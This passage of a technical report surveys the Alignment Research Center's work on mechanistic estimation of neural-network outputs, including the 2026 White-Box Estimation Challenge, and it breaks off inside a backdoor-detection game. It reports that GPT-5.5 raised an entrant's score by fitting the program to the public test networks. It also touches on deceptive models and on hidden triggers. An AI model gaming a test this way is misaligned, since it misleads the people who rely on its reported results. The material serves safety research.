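ARC's general conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Its first version concerns a network M_θ with architecture M and weights θ. The network turns a string of random bits, x, into a number, and the task is to estimate the average of that number, E[M_θ(x)]. M_θ can include the detector C. It can also include a program that turns random bits into realistic inputs, such as pictures of animals, so the conjecture isn't limited to networks that process noise.

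According to the conjecture, every architecture M has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π whose length is at most of order |θ|, the length of the list of weights. For every tolerance ε above 0, they meet three conditions:

1. G runs in time of order Time(M_θ)/ε², where Time(M_θ) is the time the network takes to process one input.
2. (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var[M_θ(x)], where Var is the variance of the output over random inputs.
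3. G is mechanistic.

"Of order" means up to a constant factor. The limits on time and error match those of random sampling, since averaging 1/ε² random runs gives a mean squared error of ε² times the variance.

With ε = 0.1, for example, sampling uses 100 runs. For the two logic gates that share an input, the variance is 7/64, so G's squared error can be at most 7/6,400, or about 0.0011. The naive estimate of 1/16 has a squared error of about 0.0039, so it fails. If π includes the fact that the gates share an input, G returns exactly 1/8 and passes at every tolerance.

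A single G has to work for every possible set of weights, but each set gets its own π. ARC limits the length of π partly because it wants to build explanations while a network is training, without adding much computation. It also has a philosophical reason, based on the no-coincidence principle. It would be an outrageous coincidence if a network contained far more structure than its weights could describe.

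### Why reasoning might keep up

Random sampling is hard to match because a random selection of inputs is usually representative. Suppose a circuit takes 100 random bits and returns 0 or 1. A simple heuristic argument gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. With 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, the difference is far too large to be due to chance, so ARC expects the circuit to have some structure that explains it.

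Several gates may share inputs, in which case π can include that fact and G can correct its estimate without running the circuit. Or only the first ten bits may affect the output. That leaves 1,024 cases, and chance alone could easily make 502 of them return 1 instead of 512. No explanation can predict that number, but π can include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and G can use its time to check the 1,024 cases.

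The ten-bit circuit also shows why ARC aims only to match sampling. If G has time for only 512 runs, it can check half of the cases and presume that the other half split evenly, which gives a mean squared error of about 1/8,192. Sampling with the same number of runs gives about 1/2,048. G's error is only four times smaller because the results of the unchecked cases are a matter of chance and can't be deduced.

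Trained networks should have much more structure than this circuit, so ARC expects an estimator that can match sampling on every set of weights to far outperform sampling on trained networks. This is plausible, but the principle doesn't guarantee it. The case for using such estimators to prevent catastrophes depends on ARC being right about this.

Importance sampling beat ARC's methods on language models, which may also make simple sampling seem too weak a benchmark. ARC believes that mechanistic estimators can match cleverer sampling methods too, because those methods gain their advantage from structure that an explanation could also describe. The principle almost implies this. One can treat a clever sampling method as the network, with its random choices as the input and its estimate as the output. If the method is right on average, the principle with ε = 1 gives a mechanistic estimator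 that is at least as accurate in about the same time. The argument is incomplete because it may require a different G for each method.

### An explanation that contains the answer

ARC knew that its first version didn't work, because π could simply contain the network's average output and G could copy it. This would meet the limits on length, time and error without describing any structure.

The revised version gives the network an additional random input c, called the context. One can think of c as the start of a prompt and x as the rest. G has to estimate the average over x for a context that nobody knew when writing π. The condition on its error becomes

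E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

where E_c is the average over contexts, and E_x and Var_x are the average and variance over x for a given context. If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible contexts, far too many for π to list the answers. An explanation that describes how the network works would help with all of them.

ARC requires accuracy only on average over c, not for each c. In some architectures, c could be a program that the network runs on x. If ARC required accuracy for every c, G would have to estimate the output of even the most difficult program with no explanation of it, since π can't depend on c.

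Because of the context c, the principle also covers problems that involve no training. If θ is empty and c contains all the weights, the network is random and π has nothing to describe. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) covers several such problems, including random logic puzzles and the permanents of random matrices.

The most ambitious case is a universal architecture, which treats θ as a program and runs it for up to a million steps. An estimator for it would work for every other architecture too, because one can write any network as a program. If the program is in c rather than in θ, G gets no explanation, but its estimates would still have to approach the right answer for every program as its computing time increased. G would therefore probably have to search for structure on its own. Neyman calls this version "arguably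 bold".

None of these versions requires G to verify π. Suppose someone tries a great many random functions and keeps the one whose average output is furthest from a half. The function has no structure that accounts for its average, which is unusual only because of the search. π can include the fact that the function was selected this way, but G can't verify this within its time limit. Allowing enough time could mean multiplying the limit by |θ|, which is a billion for a network with a billion weights. ARC doesn't expect this to be feasible.

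This brings back the danger of arguments selected to mislead. ARC answers that a fixed procedure, with guaranteed average accuracy, would produce the explanations during training. The revised principle doesn't provide this protection by itself, because it requires only that a good explanation exists.

### What "mechanistic" means

Without the third condition, the principle would be almost trivial, because sampling already meets the limits on time and, on average, error. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *Competing with sampling* illustrates the idea with an example in which π contains only a simple heuristic argument that the network's average output is 0. G runs the network on a hundred different n-bit inputs, and the output is 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, assuming that the other inputs behave the same way. A mechanistic estimator would count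 only the hundred inputs it has checked and keep its estimate of 0 for the rest, like the deductive estimator in the 2022 example of the sum. It would therefore return 100/2ⁿ, which is about 0.0001 if n is 20.

Gabriel Wu's *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025) used an earlier form of the example, in which G's default guess for each input is 1/2. With 20-bit inputs, a hundred outputs of 1 would raise G's estimate of the average output from 0.5 to only 0.50005.

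If the network returns 1 for every input, the sampling estimate is exactly right and the mechanistic estimate is badly wrong. ARC accepts this because it believes that such a network always has a short explanation, and G can return 1 once it has that explanation. An output that never changes has zero variance, so the principle allows G no error at any tolerance.

The random context is also a weaker safeguard here, because if the average is 1 for every c, π can simply be a short statement of that fact, much as it could in the failed first version. Only the third condition, which is undefined, could distinguish that bare statement from a real explanation.

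ARC's usual rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Winer, writing for ARC in June 2026, applies this rule to the parts of a network as well as the whole. If two neurons rise and fall together on a hundred sample inputs, a mechanistic estimator can't assume that they do so on other inputs. Nor can it draw a hundred samples from a complicated object it has derived from the network and assume that they are typical. Winer connects this strictness with models that behave well in order to deceive people. The aim is to break a model into simple pieces that can't act together to deceive, so that no step relies on good behaviour continuing.

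In 2025 ARC suggested a rough test for whether an algorithm is mechanistic, which is whether it avoids random sampling, but warned that the test was not entirely correct. Winer gives a case in which it fails. Take the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, and score each one +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose 1,000 of them are picked at random to estimate the average score, and their scores add up to 40. A sampling method divides 40 by 1,000 and gets 0.04. A mechanistic estimator can start from an average of 0 and assume that the scores of different numbers are unrelated, so it divides 40 by 2³⁰ and gets about 0.00000004. Both methods choose numbers at random, but only the sampling method assumes that the unchecked numbers have the same average score as the checked ones.

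Winer also allows ordinary sampling for facts about the world. ARC cannot learn from a model's weights how often people ask it for help with homework, so someone has to count the requests. Winer sees little danger in this, because training has shaped the model, but not the world, to look good to people and perhaps to fool them. A mechanistic estimator could use sample inputs to work out the distribution they came from, then deduce how the model behaves on that distribution.

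ARC's researchers have set different limits on the use of random samples. One method in Gabriel Wu's thesis models each layer of a network as a bell curve, which involves a calculation in two variables that has no exact formula. Wu saw no philosophical objection to approximating it numerically, even with random samples, because a modest number of samples can cover a two-dimensional space well. Winer's rule, taken literally, would forbid random samples even in this case.

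Such borderline cases matter little for individual results. Cumulant propagation is mechanistic by any of these accounts because it never runs the network on any input, and researchers can measure its error and running time. Hilton could therefore report in May 2026 that a form of it significantly outperforms sampling on wide random networks.

The lack of a definition of "mechanistic" is a much bigger problem for the general conjecture, because nobody can fully prove or refute a statement when one of its three conditions is undefined. Hilton has said that the evidence for the conjecture consists mainly of examples where it appears to hold, the absence of compelling counterexamples, and more abstract philosophical reasoning. The absence of counterexamples is weaker evidence than it would be if the conjecture were exact, because a defender could answer a proposed counterexample by counting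 another algorithm as mechanistic. ARC says its researchers have strong enough opinions about the word to guide their work. That is reasonable for a research standard, but it is a weak basis for believing that the principle holds for every computation.

### A stronger conjecture fails

The missing definition also makes it harder to hand the problem to AI systems, which are much better at working with purely formal properties. In its 2026 project, ARC searched for a formal substitute. Hilton and colleagues had conjectured that a mechanistic estimator can always do strictly better than sampling, by enough that its cumulative squared error is finite.

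To calculate this quantity, one adds up an estimator's mean squared error when it has time for one run of the process, for two runs, for three, and so on. For sampling, the total is

Var × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

which grows without limit, though slowly. After a million terms it is only about 14 times the variance. To keep the total finite, an estimator's error has to shrink slightly faster than sampling's, which amounts to a speed-up that grows with the logarithm of the computing time. The ten-bit circuit meets this test. G's errors add up to about 1/8 and then stop, because after 1,024 runs it has checked every case.

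If such an estimator had always existed, ARC might have found mechanistic estimators by asking AI systems to search for a finite total, without defining "mechanistic" at all. It found several problems in which the conjecture holds:

- One is estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random k-CNF formula, a list of clauses that each require at least one of k simple conditions to be true. If k is 3, a random assignment satisfies each clause with a probability of 7/8, so presuming independence gives (7/8)¹⁰, or about 26 per cent, for ten clauses. The mechanistic estimator improves on this with methods from ARC's earlier work on random products.
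- Another is the contraction of random tensors, which are grids of numbers with any number of dimensions. Contraction multiplies their entries and adds up the results, as in matrix multiplication.
- The conjecture also holds for the covariance of the output of a chain of linear operations. Here the estimator succeeds even for the worst possible choice of operations, and not just for random ones.

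The paper on these results was almost ready when OpenAI's model found the counterexample to the general conjecture, with help from Gabriel Wu, who was by then at OpenAI. ARC has not written up the counterexample properly, but it published a short summary generated by another OpenAI model.

The counterexample is a process with B layers, where B is a large power of two. Each layer has random tables that send each of B states to a state in the next layer. An input starts in a random state and passes through the tables, and the process returns +1 or −1 depending on which half of the states the input ends in. Inputs belong to groups with different tables. The groups merge from layer to layer, so each table in an early layer affects a tiny share of the inputs, while the last table affects them all.

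Following a path directly takes B sequential steps, because each lookup depends on the one before. But once two paths reach the same state in the same layer, they stay together. The process can in advance calculate a stretch of path from a fixed state in every layer, then follow the input's own path until it meets one of these stretches and jump to the end of that stretch.

If B is 2²⁰, about a million, each stretch covers 65,536 layers, and the input's path almost always meets one within 4,096 steps. The process then needs at most about 260,000 rounds of lookups instead of a million, and the proportion of rounds it saves grows with B. Each round looks up one entry in every layer, and the model found a way to encode the tables so that a round takes little computation.

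The conjecture measures an estimator's time in runs of the process, so a faster process leaves the estimator less time to work out the average over all inputs. The disproof shows that no estimator can always achieve the conjectured speed-up within that time.

The counterexample disproves only a version of the conjecture that counts how many random values an estimator looks up. Extending the result to the main conjecture, which concerns computing time, may require assuming that certain problems are hard to compute. Hilton and colleagues are confident that the obstacle is fundamental and that the model's counterexample does not merely rely on a loophole in the wording.

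The result does not refute the matching sampling principle, because an estimator can equal sampling at every level of computing time and still have an infinite total. Hilton and colleagues say the result has made them only slightly less confident in the principle. It counts more heavily against finding a simple formal substitute for the principle, and against their method of building estimates from independent contributions. The estimators for the three special cases still work.

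Even if the conjecture had been true, a finite total would not have been enough to show that an estimator was mechanistic. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their sample inputs evenly instead of choosing them at random, often outperform random sampling in the same way, but they still rely on the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC sometimes still asks AI systems to find algorithms that outperform random sampling in this way, but a person has to judge whether the resulting algorithm is mechanistic.

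## Estimating random networks without running them

ARC's strongest result concerns multilayer perceptrons with random weights, the state every network is in before training. Hilton compares the problem to the base case of a proof by induction. ARC wants to estimate a network's average output before training, then keep the estimate accurate as training changes the weights. Random weights contain no learned structure, so the estimator doesn't need an explanation π.

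Wu and colleagues consider networks in which every layer has the same number of neurons, n, called the width. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by an n × n grid of weights, and each hidden layer then applies an activation function, usually ReLU. The inputs and weights are drawn independently at random from bell curves. The task is to estimate each output's average over all inputs for a given set of weights.

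Most of the theory of random networks fixes the input and averages over the weights, rather than fixing the weights and averaging over inputs. That would not help here, because the last layer's weights are as often negative as positive, so the answer would always be zero. A particular network's average over inputs can be well above or below zero. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project helped fund the research.

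### Carrying cumulants from layer to layer

The method is a form of cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues had described in 2022 for circuits that add and multiply. Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are averages, and the second-order ones are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. To calculate a cumulant, one takes the average of a product and subtracts whatever the lower orders already account for:

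κ[X] = E[X]

κ[X, Y] = E[XY] − κ[X]κ[Y]

κ[X, Y, Z] = E[XYZ] − κ[X]κ[Y, Z] − κ[Y]κ[X, Z] − κ[Z]κ[X, Y] − κ[X]κ[Y]κ[Z]

If X and Y are independent, then κ[X, Y] is zero, so one way to apply the presumption of independence is to treat a cumulant as zero until someone has calculated it.

For example, let a and b be standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.6. Let h₁ = ReLU(a) and h₂ = ReLU(b), and let the network output ReLU(h₁ − h₂). Both h₁ and h₂ have a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, so their difference has a mean of 0. If h₁ and h₂ were independent, the variance of their difference would be 0.682. A normal variable with mean 0 and that variance has a mean of 0.329 after ReLU.

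But h₁ and h₂ tend to rise and fall together. Their covariance is 0.180, which lowers the variance of the difference to 0.322 and the estimate to 0.227. The true average is 0.178, so tracking the covariance removes about two thirds of the error. The remaining error arises because the difference does not follow a bell curve. It is exactly 0 in the 35 per cent of cases where a and b are both negative. Higher cumulants describe such departures from a bell curve, and including the fourth-order cumulant of the difference lowers the estimate to 0.206.

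Finding the covariance of h₁ and h₂ without sampling requires a formula for what ReLU does to a bell curve. Wu and colleagues use a Hermite expansion, which writes a function as a weighted sum of the polynomials 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. When z follows a standard bell curve, these polynomials are uncorrelated with one another, and stopping the sum early gives the best approximation of that degree. For ReLU the expansion begins

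ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) + …

If two standard bell-curve numbers have correlation ρ, it follows that after ReLU their covariance is

0.25ρ + 0.0796ρ² + 0.0066ρ⁴ + …

With ρ = 0.6, the first two terms already give 0.1786, against a true value of 0.1796.

The algorithm for a whole network first chooses K, the highest order of cumulant to track, and then works as follows:

1. Start with the input, which has averages of 0, variances of 1 and no other cumulants.
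2. At each matrix multiplication, combine the old cumulants using the weights. Averages need one copy of the weight matrix, covariances need two, and cumulants of order k need k copies.
3. At each activation function, use the Hermite expansion to calculate the new cumulants up to order K, and drop the smaller terms.
4. After the last layer, return the averages.

In this form, the algorithm makes an error in the neurons' variances that does not shrink as the network gets wider. The covariance of two different neurons in a wide network is typically about 1/√n, or 1/16 at width 256, so its higher powers are tiny and dropping them does little harm. But a neuron's correlation with itself is 1 at any width, and so are its higher powers. For h₁, the first two terms give a variance of 0.330 instead of 0.341, an error of about 3 per cent.

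Wu and colleagues therefore expand the powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. For instance, the average of ReLU(a)² gives the variance of h₁ directly. They call the resulting quantities power cumulants. When K is odd, they also add a total from the next order up. If K is 1, for example, the algorithm tracks the averages and the sum of all the variances.

Both changes came from the mathematical analysis of the errors, and an experiment confirmed that they are necessary. On networks with 4 hidden layers, the full algorithm's mean squared error fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the networks grew wider. When the researchers removed the two changes, the error no longer fell with width.

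The remaining difficulty is the amount of computation. There is a third-order cumulant for every three neurons in a layer, nearly 17 million at width 256, and multiplying them all by the weights takes about n⁴ operations, where n is the width. The factorised version of the algorithm never writes them out. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, an entrant in a contest that ARC held later, describes the third-order cumulants as a sum of sources. Each ReLU layer adds its own departure from a bell curve, which the algorithm stores as a few n × n matrices and updates at every later layer. This gives the same answer in about n³ operations. However, deeper networks have more sources to update at each layer, so the number of operations grows with the square of the depth.

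### Two theorems and their limits

Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of a fixed depth, the basic algorithm achieves a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε². Sampling takes the same order of time to reach that error, since it needs about 1/ε² runs, each with about n² operations per layer. They also prove that the factorised version takes time of order n/ε², provided that ε² is at most of order 1/n², which makes it faster than sampling by a factor of n.

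This factor comes from comparing how many operations the two methods take. Tracking cumulants up to order K gives an error of about 1/nᴷ, and when K is at least 3 the factorised version takes about nᴷ operations. Suppose someone needs an error slightly smaller than 1/n². Tracking second-order cumulants is not quite accurate enough, and tracking third-order ones takes n³ operations. Sampling would take about n² runs of n² operations each, or n⁴ in total. For an error of 1/n³, the factorised version still takes n³ operations, but sampling takes n⁵. The factorised version therefore takes fewer operations by a factor of n in the least favourable case, ignoring constants, which can be large.

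The theorems concern the average error over random weights, so the estimate for a particular network could be much worse. They also require polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. The researchers believe that more work would extend the proofs to other functions, and their experiments with ReLU, GeLU and tanh gave similar results.

Depth is a more serious limit. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for a network with L hidden layers, the error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. Going from 2 layers to 8 could then multiply the error of the fourth-order method by 4⁴, or 256. They do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the depth grows without limit, or in a network of fixed width as the required error shrinks towards zero.

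### Tests at realistic widths

The theorems guarantee an advantage for sufficiently wide networks but do not specify the width required. Wu and colleagues tested networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. To find the true averages, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs, far more than any of the tested methods could use.

At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the factorised algorithm's error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With 4 layers it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With 8 layers the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Tracking more cumulants could also make the estimate worse in narrow networks. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs evenly, improved on random inputs by a factor of only 1 to 10.

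These figures count operations rather than running time. They leave out redundant calculations that the existing code performs but better code could avoid. Much of the algorithm's running time also goes to minor steps that contribute few operations. The method's gain is therefore real, but someone who ran the published code would not see all of it in the running time.

The algorithm did particularly well on rare events. To test this, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a check on whether its input was greater than 3, which turns the average they were estimating into a small probability. They gave the third-order method about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network. Its typical error was under 30 per cent even for probabilities of about one in 570,000, which sampling on that budget would almost always estimate as zero. It outperformed sampling and three other methods until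 the probability approached one in 57 million. Sampling methods had done better in ARC's earlier tests on language models, but those models contained learned structure.

One can also train a network on such estimates by calculating how they change when a weight changes. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, both with 4 hidden layers, in an experiment they call mechanistic distillation. They estimated the average difference between the two networks from their weights, without comparing them on sample inputs, and adjusted the smaller network to reduce that difference. This worked, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient. One possible reason is that the smaller network stopped being random as soon as training began, so the algorithm's guarantees no longer applied to it.

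Parts of the method are older than ARC. Wu and colleagues trace formulas for the average and variance of a neuron's output to at least 1999. They also credit Fischer and colleagues, who in 2022 explained how to apply cumulant propagation to these networks and used it to train small models, though in practice they stopped at covariances. ARC extended the method to any order, proved how the error shrinks with width, and used that analysis to repair the algorithm.

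### Half-spaces, formulas and permanents

Eight days after the paper's announcement, Hilton and colleagues published an interim account of a related method for problems outside neural networks. In each problem, the quantity to estimate is the average of a product of k factors:

M(c, x) = F(c₁, x) × F(c₂, x) × … × F(cₖ, x)

Here c₁ to cₖ are random but known, and the average is over x. The same form covers three quite different problems:

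- In the half-space problem, each cᵢ defines a random plane through the centre of a space and picks one side of it. F is 1 if the point x is on that side and 0 otherwise, so the average is the share of the space on the right side of every plane. This is also the chance that all the outputs of a single ReLU layer are active.
- For a random logical formula, each cᵢ is a clause, and F is 1 if the assignment x makes the clause true. The average is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the whole formula.
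- For the permanent of a random grid of 0s and 1s, x picks one entry from each row without using any column twice, and F is the entry it picks from row i. Multiplying the average by the number of possible choices of x gives the permanent.

Multiplying all the factors exactly would take exponential time, because the intermediate result grows more complicated with each factor. Hilton and colleagues instead multiply in one factor exactly, simplify the result, and repeat with the next factor. They call this kind of method a deduction–projection estimator, which Gabriel Wu had studied in the thesis mentioned earlier.

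A formula with two clauses shows what the simplification has to preserve. Suppose the first clause is "p or q or r" and the second is "not p or s or t". Each is true for 7/8 of all assignments, so presuming independence gives an estimate of (7/8)², or about 76.6 per cent, for the share that satisfies both. But p is true in 4/7 of the assignments that satisfy the first clause, instead of half. If the estimator retains this one fact, it can calculate that the second clause fails in 4/7 × 1/4 = 1/7 of those assignments. The estimate becomes 7/8 × 6/7, or 75 per cent, which is exact.

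An estimator cannot store everything about a formula with hundreds of clauses, so it needs to keep the information that will matter most once it has multiplied in the remaining factors. It can choose well because the general form of those factors is known in advance. For example, the probability that p is true is worth keeping only if later clauses are likely to contain p. Cumulant propagation works similarly, calculating the next layer's cumulants and then dropping the terms that contribute least relative to the computation they require.

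### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC's algorithm had an obvious weakness with deep networks, and ARC held a public contest to address it. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited anyone to submit a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates its average outputs. Christiano, Hilton and Wilson Wu organised the contest for ARC with AIcrowd, a company that hosts such contests. The contest allowed any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

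ARC and AIcrowd changed the size of the networks in each round:

| Round | Dates in 2026 | Width | Hidden layers | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | From May 28 | 256 | 8 | None |
| Phase 1 | From June 18 | 256 | 32 | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | Until October 17 | 1,024 | 16 | $100,000 |

Most of the prize money was for the best scores, with a first prize of $25,000 in Phase 1 and $50,000 in Phase 2, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). The prize for the best algorithmic idea was $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2. In each round, the computing budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. An entry's score was its mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget it used, counted as at least 10 per cent, and lower scores were better. Under this rule, plain sampling gains nothing from using more of the budget,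 because twice as many runs halve the error but double the share of the budget used.

In the warm-up, the leading entries seem to have been variants of ARC's third-order method, combined with small trained networks that corrected its estimates. The networks to be estimated were four times as deep in Phase 1, where the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

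jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a survey by one of the entrants, describes how these methods worked. Several teams ran the network on the same set of 66,048 inputs, which mathematicians had designed to point in evenly spread directions. One entrant proved that, in an idealised model of the network, no other fixed set of that many inputs could do more than about 0.02 per cent better, unless some inputs counted negatively towards the average. Team Puffi, in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, added a partly mechanistic correction. They estimated the averages in the ninth layer with cumulants, compared these with the averages over their chosen inputs, and used the difference to adjust the final answer. This reduced the error by about 18 per cent.

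Entries that avoided sampling did much worse at this depth. According to the survey's first version, *A technique census of Phase 1*, the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32, where the method also became unstable. The fourth-order method ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. To test how much a better algorithm of this type could achieve, one entrant supplied the true averages and covariances at every layer, which no real entry would have. A method that tracked only these would still have scored about three times worse than the top public entry.

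For Phase 2, ARC and AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower, explicitly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The ranking changed completely. 504aldo, who worked alone, was in about tenth place on September 10 with a third-order method that scored more than 200 times better than plain sampling. ARC's published algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the available compute, so much of 504aldo's work went into reducing that requirement. For example, 504aldo compressed the contributions of older layers but could not drop them, because leaving out even one made the error about four times larger.

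The public scores in the two phases were as follows. The networks differ, so scores are comparable only within a phase.

| Phase | Entry | Runs the network on inputs? | Score (billionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top public entry | Method unpublished | 18 |
| 1 | Team Puffi's best entry | Yes | 91 |
| 1 | Plain sampling | Yes | 647 |
| 1 | Team Puffi's mechanistic entry | No | 1,653 |
| 2 | Leader on September 10 | Method unpublished | About 2.7 |
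| 2 | 504aldo | No | 5.4 |
| 2 | ARC's covariance method | No | 393 |
| 2 | Plain sampling | Yes | About 1,200 |

Better sampling would probably not have closed the gap in Phase 2. Team Puffi's best entry in Phase 1 was about seven times better than plain sampling, and the same improvement in Phase 2 would still have left it about thirty times behind 504aldo. This strongly supports ARC's claim about wide networks, but it doesn't address the problem of depth, because the organisers had halved the number of layers. jamesrahenry compared a simple analytic method with plain sampling at several sizes and found that sampling overtook it before 24 layers at width 64, but not until at least 48 layers at width 1,024. At the size used in Phase 1, the two were roughly equal.

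AIcrowd planned to award the prizes based on a rerun of each team's chosen entry on new networks, not on these scores, to catch programs that had been tuned to the public networks. One entrant said the Phase 2 winners would be announced on November 15. The public leaderboard had already needed correcting once. Before a final rescoring of Phase 1, two entries had scores far better than any published technique could explain, and both then disappeared from the board. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* requires prize winners to release their code under an open-source licence, so the leaders' methods should eventually become known.

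### The part played by AI assistants

ARC encouraged entrants to use language models, partly to find out whether AI systems could make progress on its problems when given a clear score to improve. The models did a large share of the work. In 504aldo's entry, Claude wrote all the code, while the human entrant chose the directions, ran the experiments and decided what to submit. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5 as a co-author. Progress on this part of the programme no longer required ARC's own staff or its founder, because an outsider with an AI assistant could take ARC's published method and, within weeks, reduce its computation enough to beat sampling on networks with 16 layers.

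The results were hard to interpret from the scores alone. One of 504aldo's largest gains came from estimating part of the fourth-order cumulants by multiplying the covariances by a single number for each layer. This halved the error with almost no extra computation, but 504aldo found the numbers by fitting them to eight public networks and could not establish why the rule works. Another entrant failed to reproduce the pattern, though the two had measured different quantities. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), the Alignment Research Center anticipates this problem by giving less credit for fitted constants and for AI-written code that nobody can decipher, and by asking entrants to label any explanation they have not checked.

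AI assistants also wasted effort and sometimes cheated. jamesrahenry reports that Pepper's entry contained a learned component, developed over about ninety experiments, that used 61 per cent of the computation and barely affected the answer. In another case, GPT-5.5 improved its score by fitting the program to the public test networks. A second AI system discovered this when the entrant asked it to check the work. A third entrant, who had not personally edited any code, suspected that so many teams had arrived at similar methods because they were asking the same few models for ideas. If so, their agreement on one set of inputs in Phase 1 is weaker evidence that nothing better exists.

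## Finding explanations for trained networks

ARC's algorithm for random networks works without an explanation because random weights contain no learned structure. Once training begins, it adds structure, and the algorithm's guarantees no longer apply. The estimator then needs an explanation, π, of that structure, and ARC needs a procedure for finding it. ARC already considered finding explanations the riskiest part of its plan when Christiano first led the organization, and it has so far found them only for very small networks.

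### Explaining a network as it trains

The matching sampling principle is only a claim that a suitable explanation exists, and it doesn't include a way to find one. The Alignment Research Center therefore has another version, called "train and explain". A training algorithm T takes a random seed s, which determines the starting weights and the choice of training data at each step, and produces a network's weights, T(s). An explaining algorithm A takes the same seed and produces an explanation, A(s). Because A has the seed, it can follow every step of training and add to the explanation as T adds structure to the weights.

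According to the conjecture, every architecture M has an estimator G, and every training algorithm T has an explaining algorithm A that takes at most a constant multiple of T's time. G must be mechanistic, it gets the same computing time as sampling, and its error must satisfy

E_{s,c}[(G(T(s), A(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_{s,c}[Var_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)]]

As in the original principle, c is a random context that nobody knew when writing the explanation, x is the rest of the input, and ε sets the accuracy. The error is now averaged over training runs as well as contexts, so A may fail on an occasional run. In the simplest case, random networks, T only picks random numbers, so A has no time to do anything useful and the explanation is empty.

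If explaining a model takes as long as training it, the developer's costs double. ARC considers this a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe. The conjecture allows any constant factor, though, and few companies would pay ten times as much to train a model. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that ARC was prepared to give up on any method that does not scale as well as training.

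### The cost of an explanation

The Alignment Research Center originally argued that finding an explanation for a network should take about as much computation as training it. It hoped that an explanation would need no more parameters than the model. If so, an explanation of why GPT-3, an early language model with 175 billion parameters, treats "happy" and "smile" as related should fit into 175 billion numbers. That is too many for a person to read, but a computer could search for them. If developers found models by trying weights at random, a random search for explanations of the same length would take no longer.

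Real training improves a model in small steps, so the argument has to hold for each step. Given a good explanation of the current model, a small change to the weights should require no larger a change to the explanation. Christiano thought that if this was true of trial-and-error changes, it was probably also true of gradient descent, the standard training method, which calculates how to adjust each weight to reduce the error.

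Christiano knew that explanations are not always shorter than what they explain. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but some regularity in a large grid might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. A search might still find such a pattern. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can cause a strong regularity only if they often form by chance, so a search through random cells would find one about as quickly as the simulation produces one. He therefore allowed the search for an explanation as much computation as it takes to find the model and run it.

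In a closely related conjecture, ARC hopes that if a network can predict in detail both how the diamond in the vault example stays safe and how a thief fools the camera, someone could efficiently find a program that distinguishes the two cases. If nobody could, even perfect labels would not be enough to train an honest reporter. Primality testing is a simple test case. Fermat's test accepts every prime, but it also accepts some composite numbers, such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17), unless the base used in the test shares a factor with the number. Christiano wanted to know whether one could mechanically turn such a test into one that rejects these composites.

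By August 2026, Christiano was arguing from the history of mathematics that gradient descent might be able to explain the much more complicated patterns it now finds, since mathematicians working by hand have found thousands of surprising patterns and reliably managed to explain them. He still thought this less likely than not.

The argument that gradient descent could find these explanations has an obvious gap. Gradient descent needs a score to improve, and ARC does not yet have a working estimator to score explanations of trained networks. When ARC first made the case, it had neither a strong argument nor a compelling counterexample. The comparison with mathematics is also generous, since mathematicians can choose which patterns to work on, while a developer has to explain whatever training produces.

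### What the finished weights can hide

Finding an explanation could be far harder than finding the model if the network has been obfuscated. Cryptographers can obfuscate a program by rewriting it so that it behaves as before but hides how it works. Under indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form that cryptographers have so far constructed mainly as a theoretical tool, no fast algorithm can tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that behave identically. Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center, accepts that analysing weights obfuscated in this way would be hopeless in the worst case.

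Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied how much this matters for detecting hidden triggers. Christiano did his part of the work before leaving ARC in April 2024. The paper defines a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class.
2. Chance picks one input, x*, to be the trigger.
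3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
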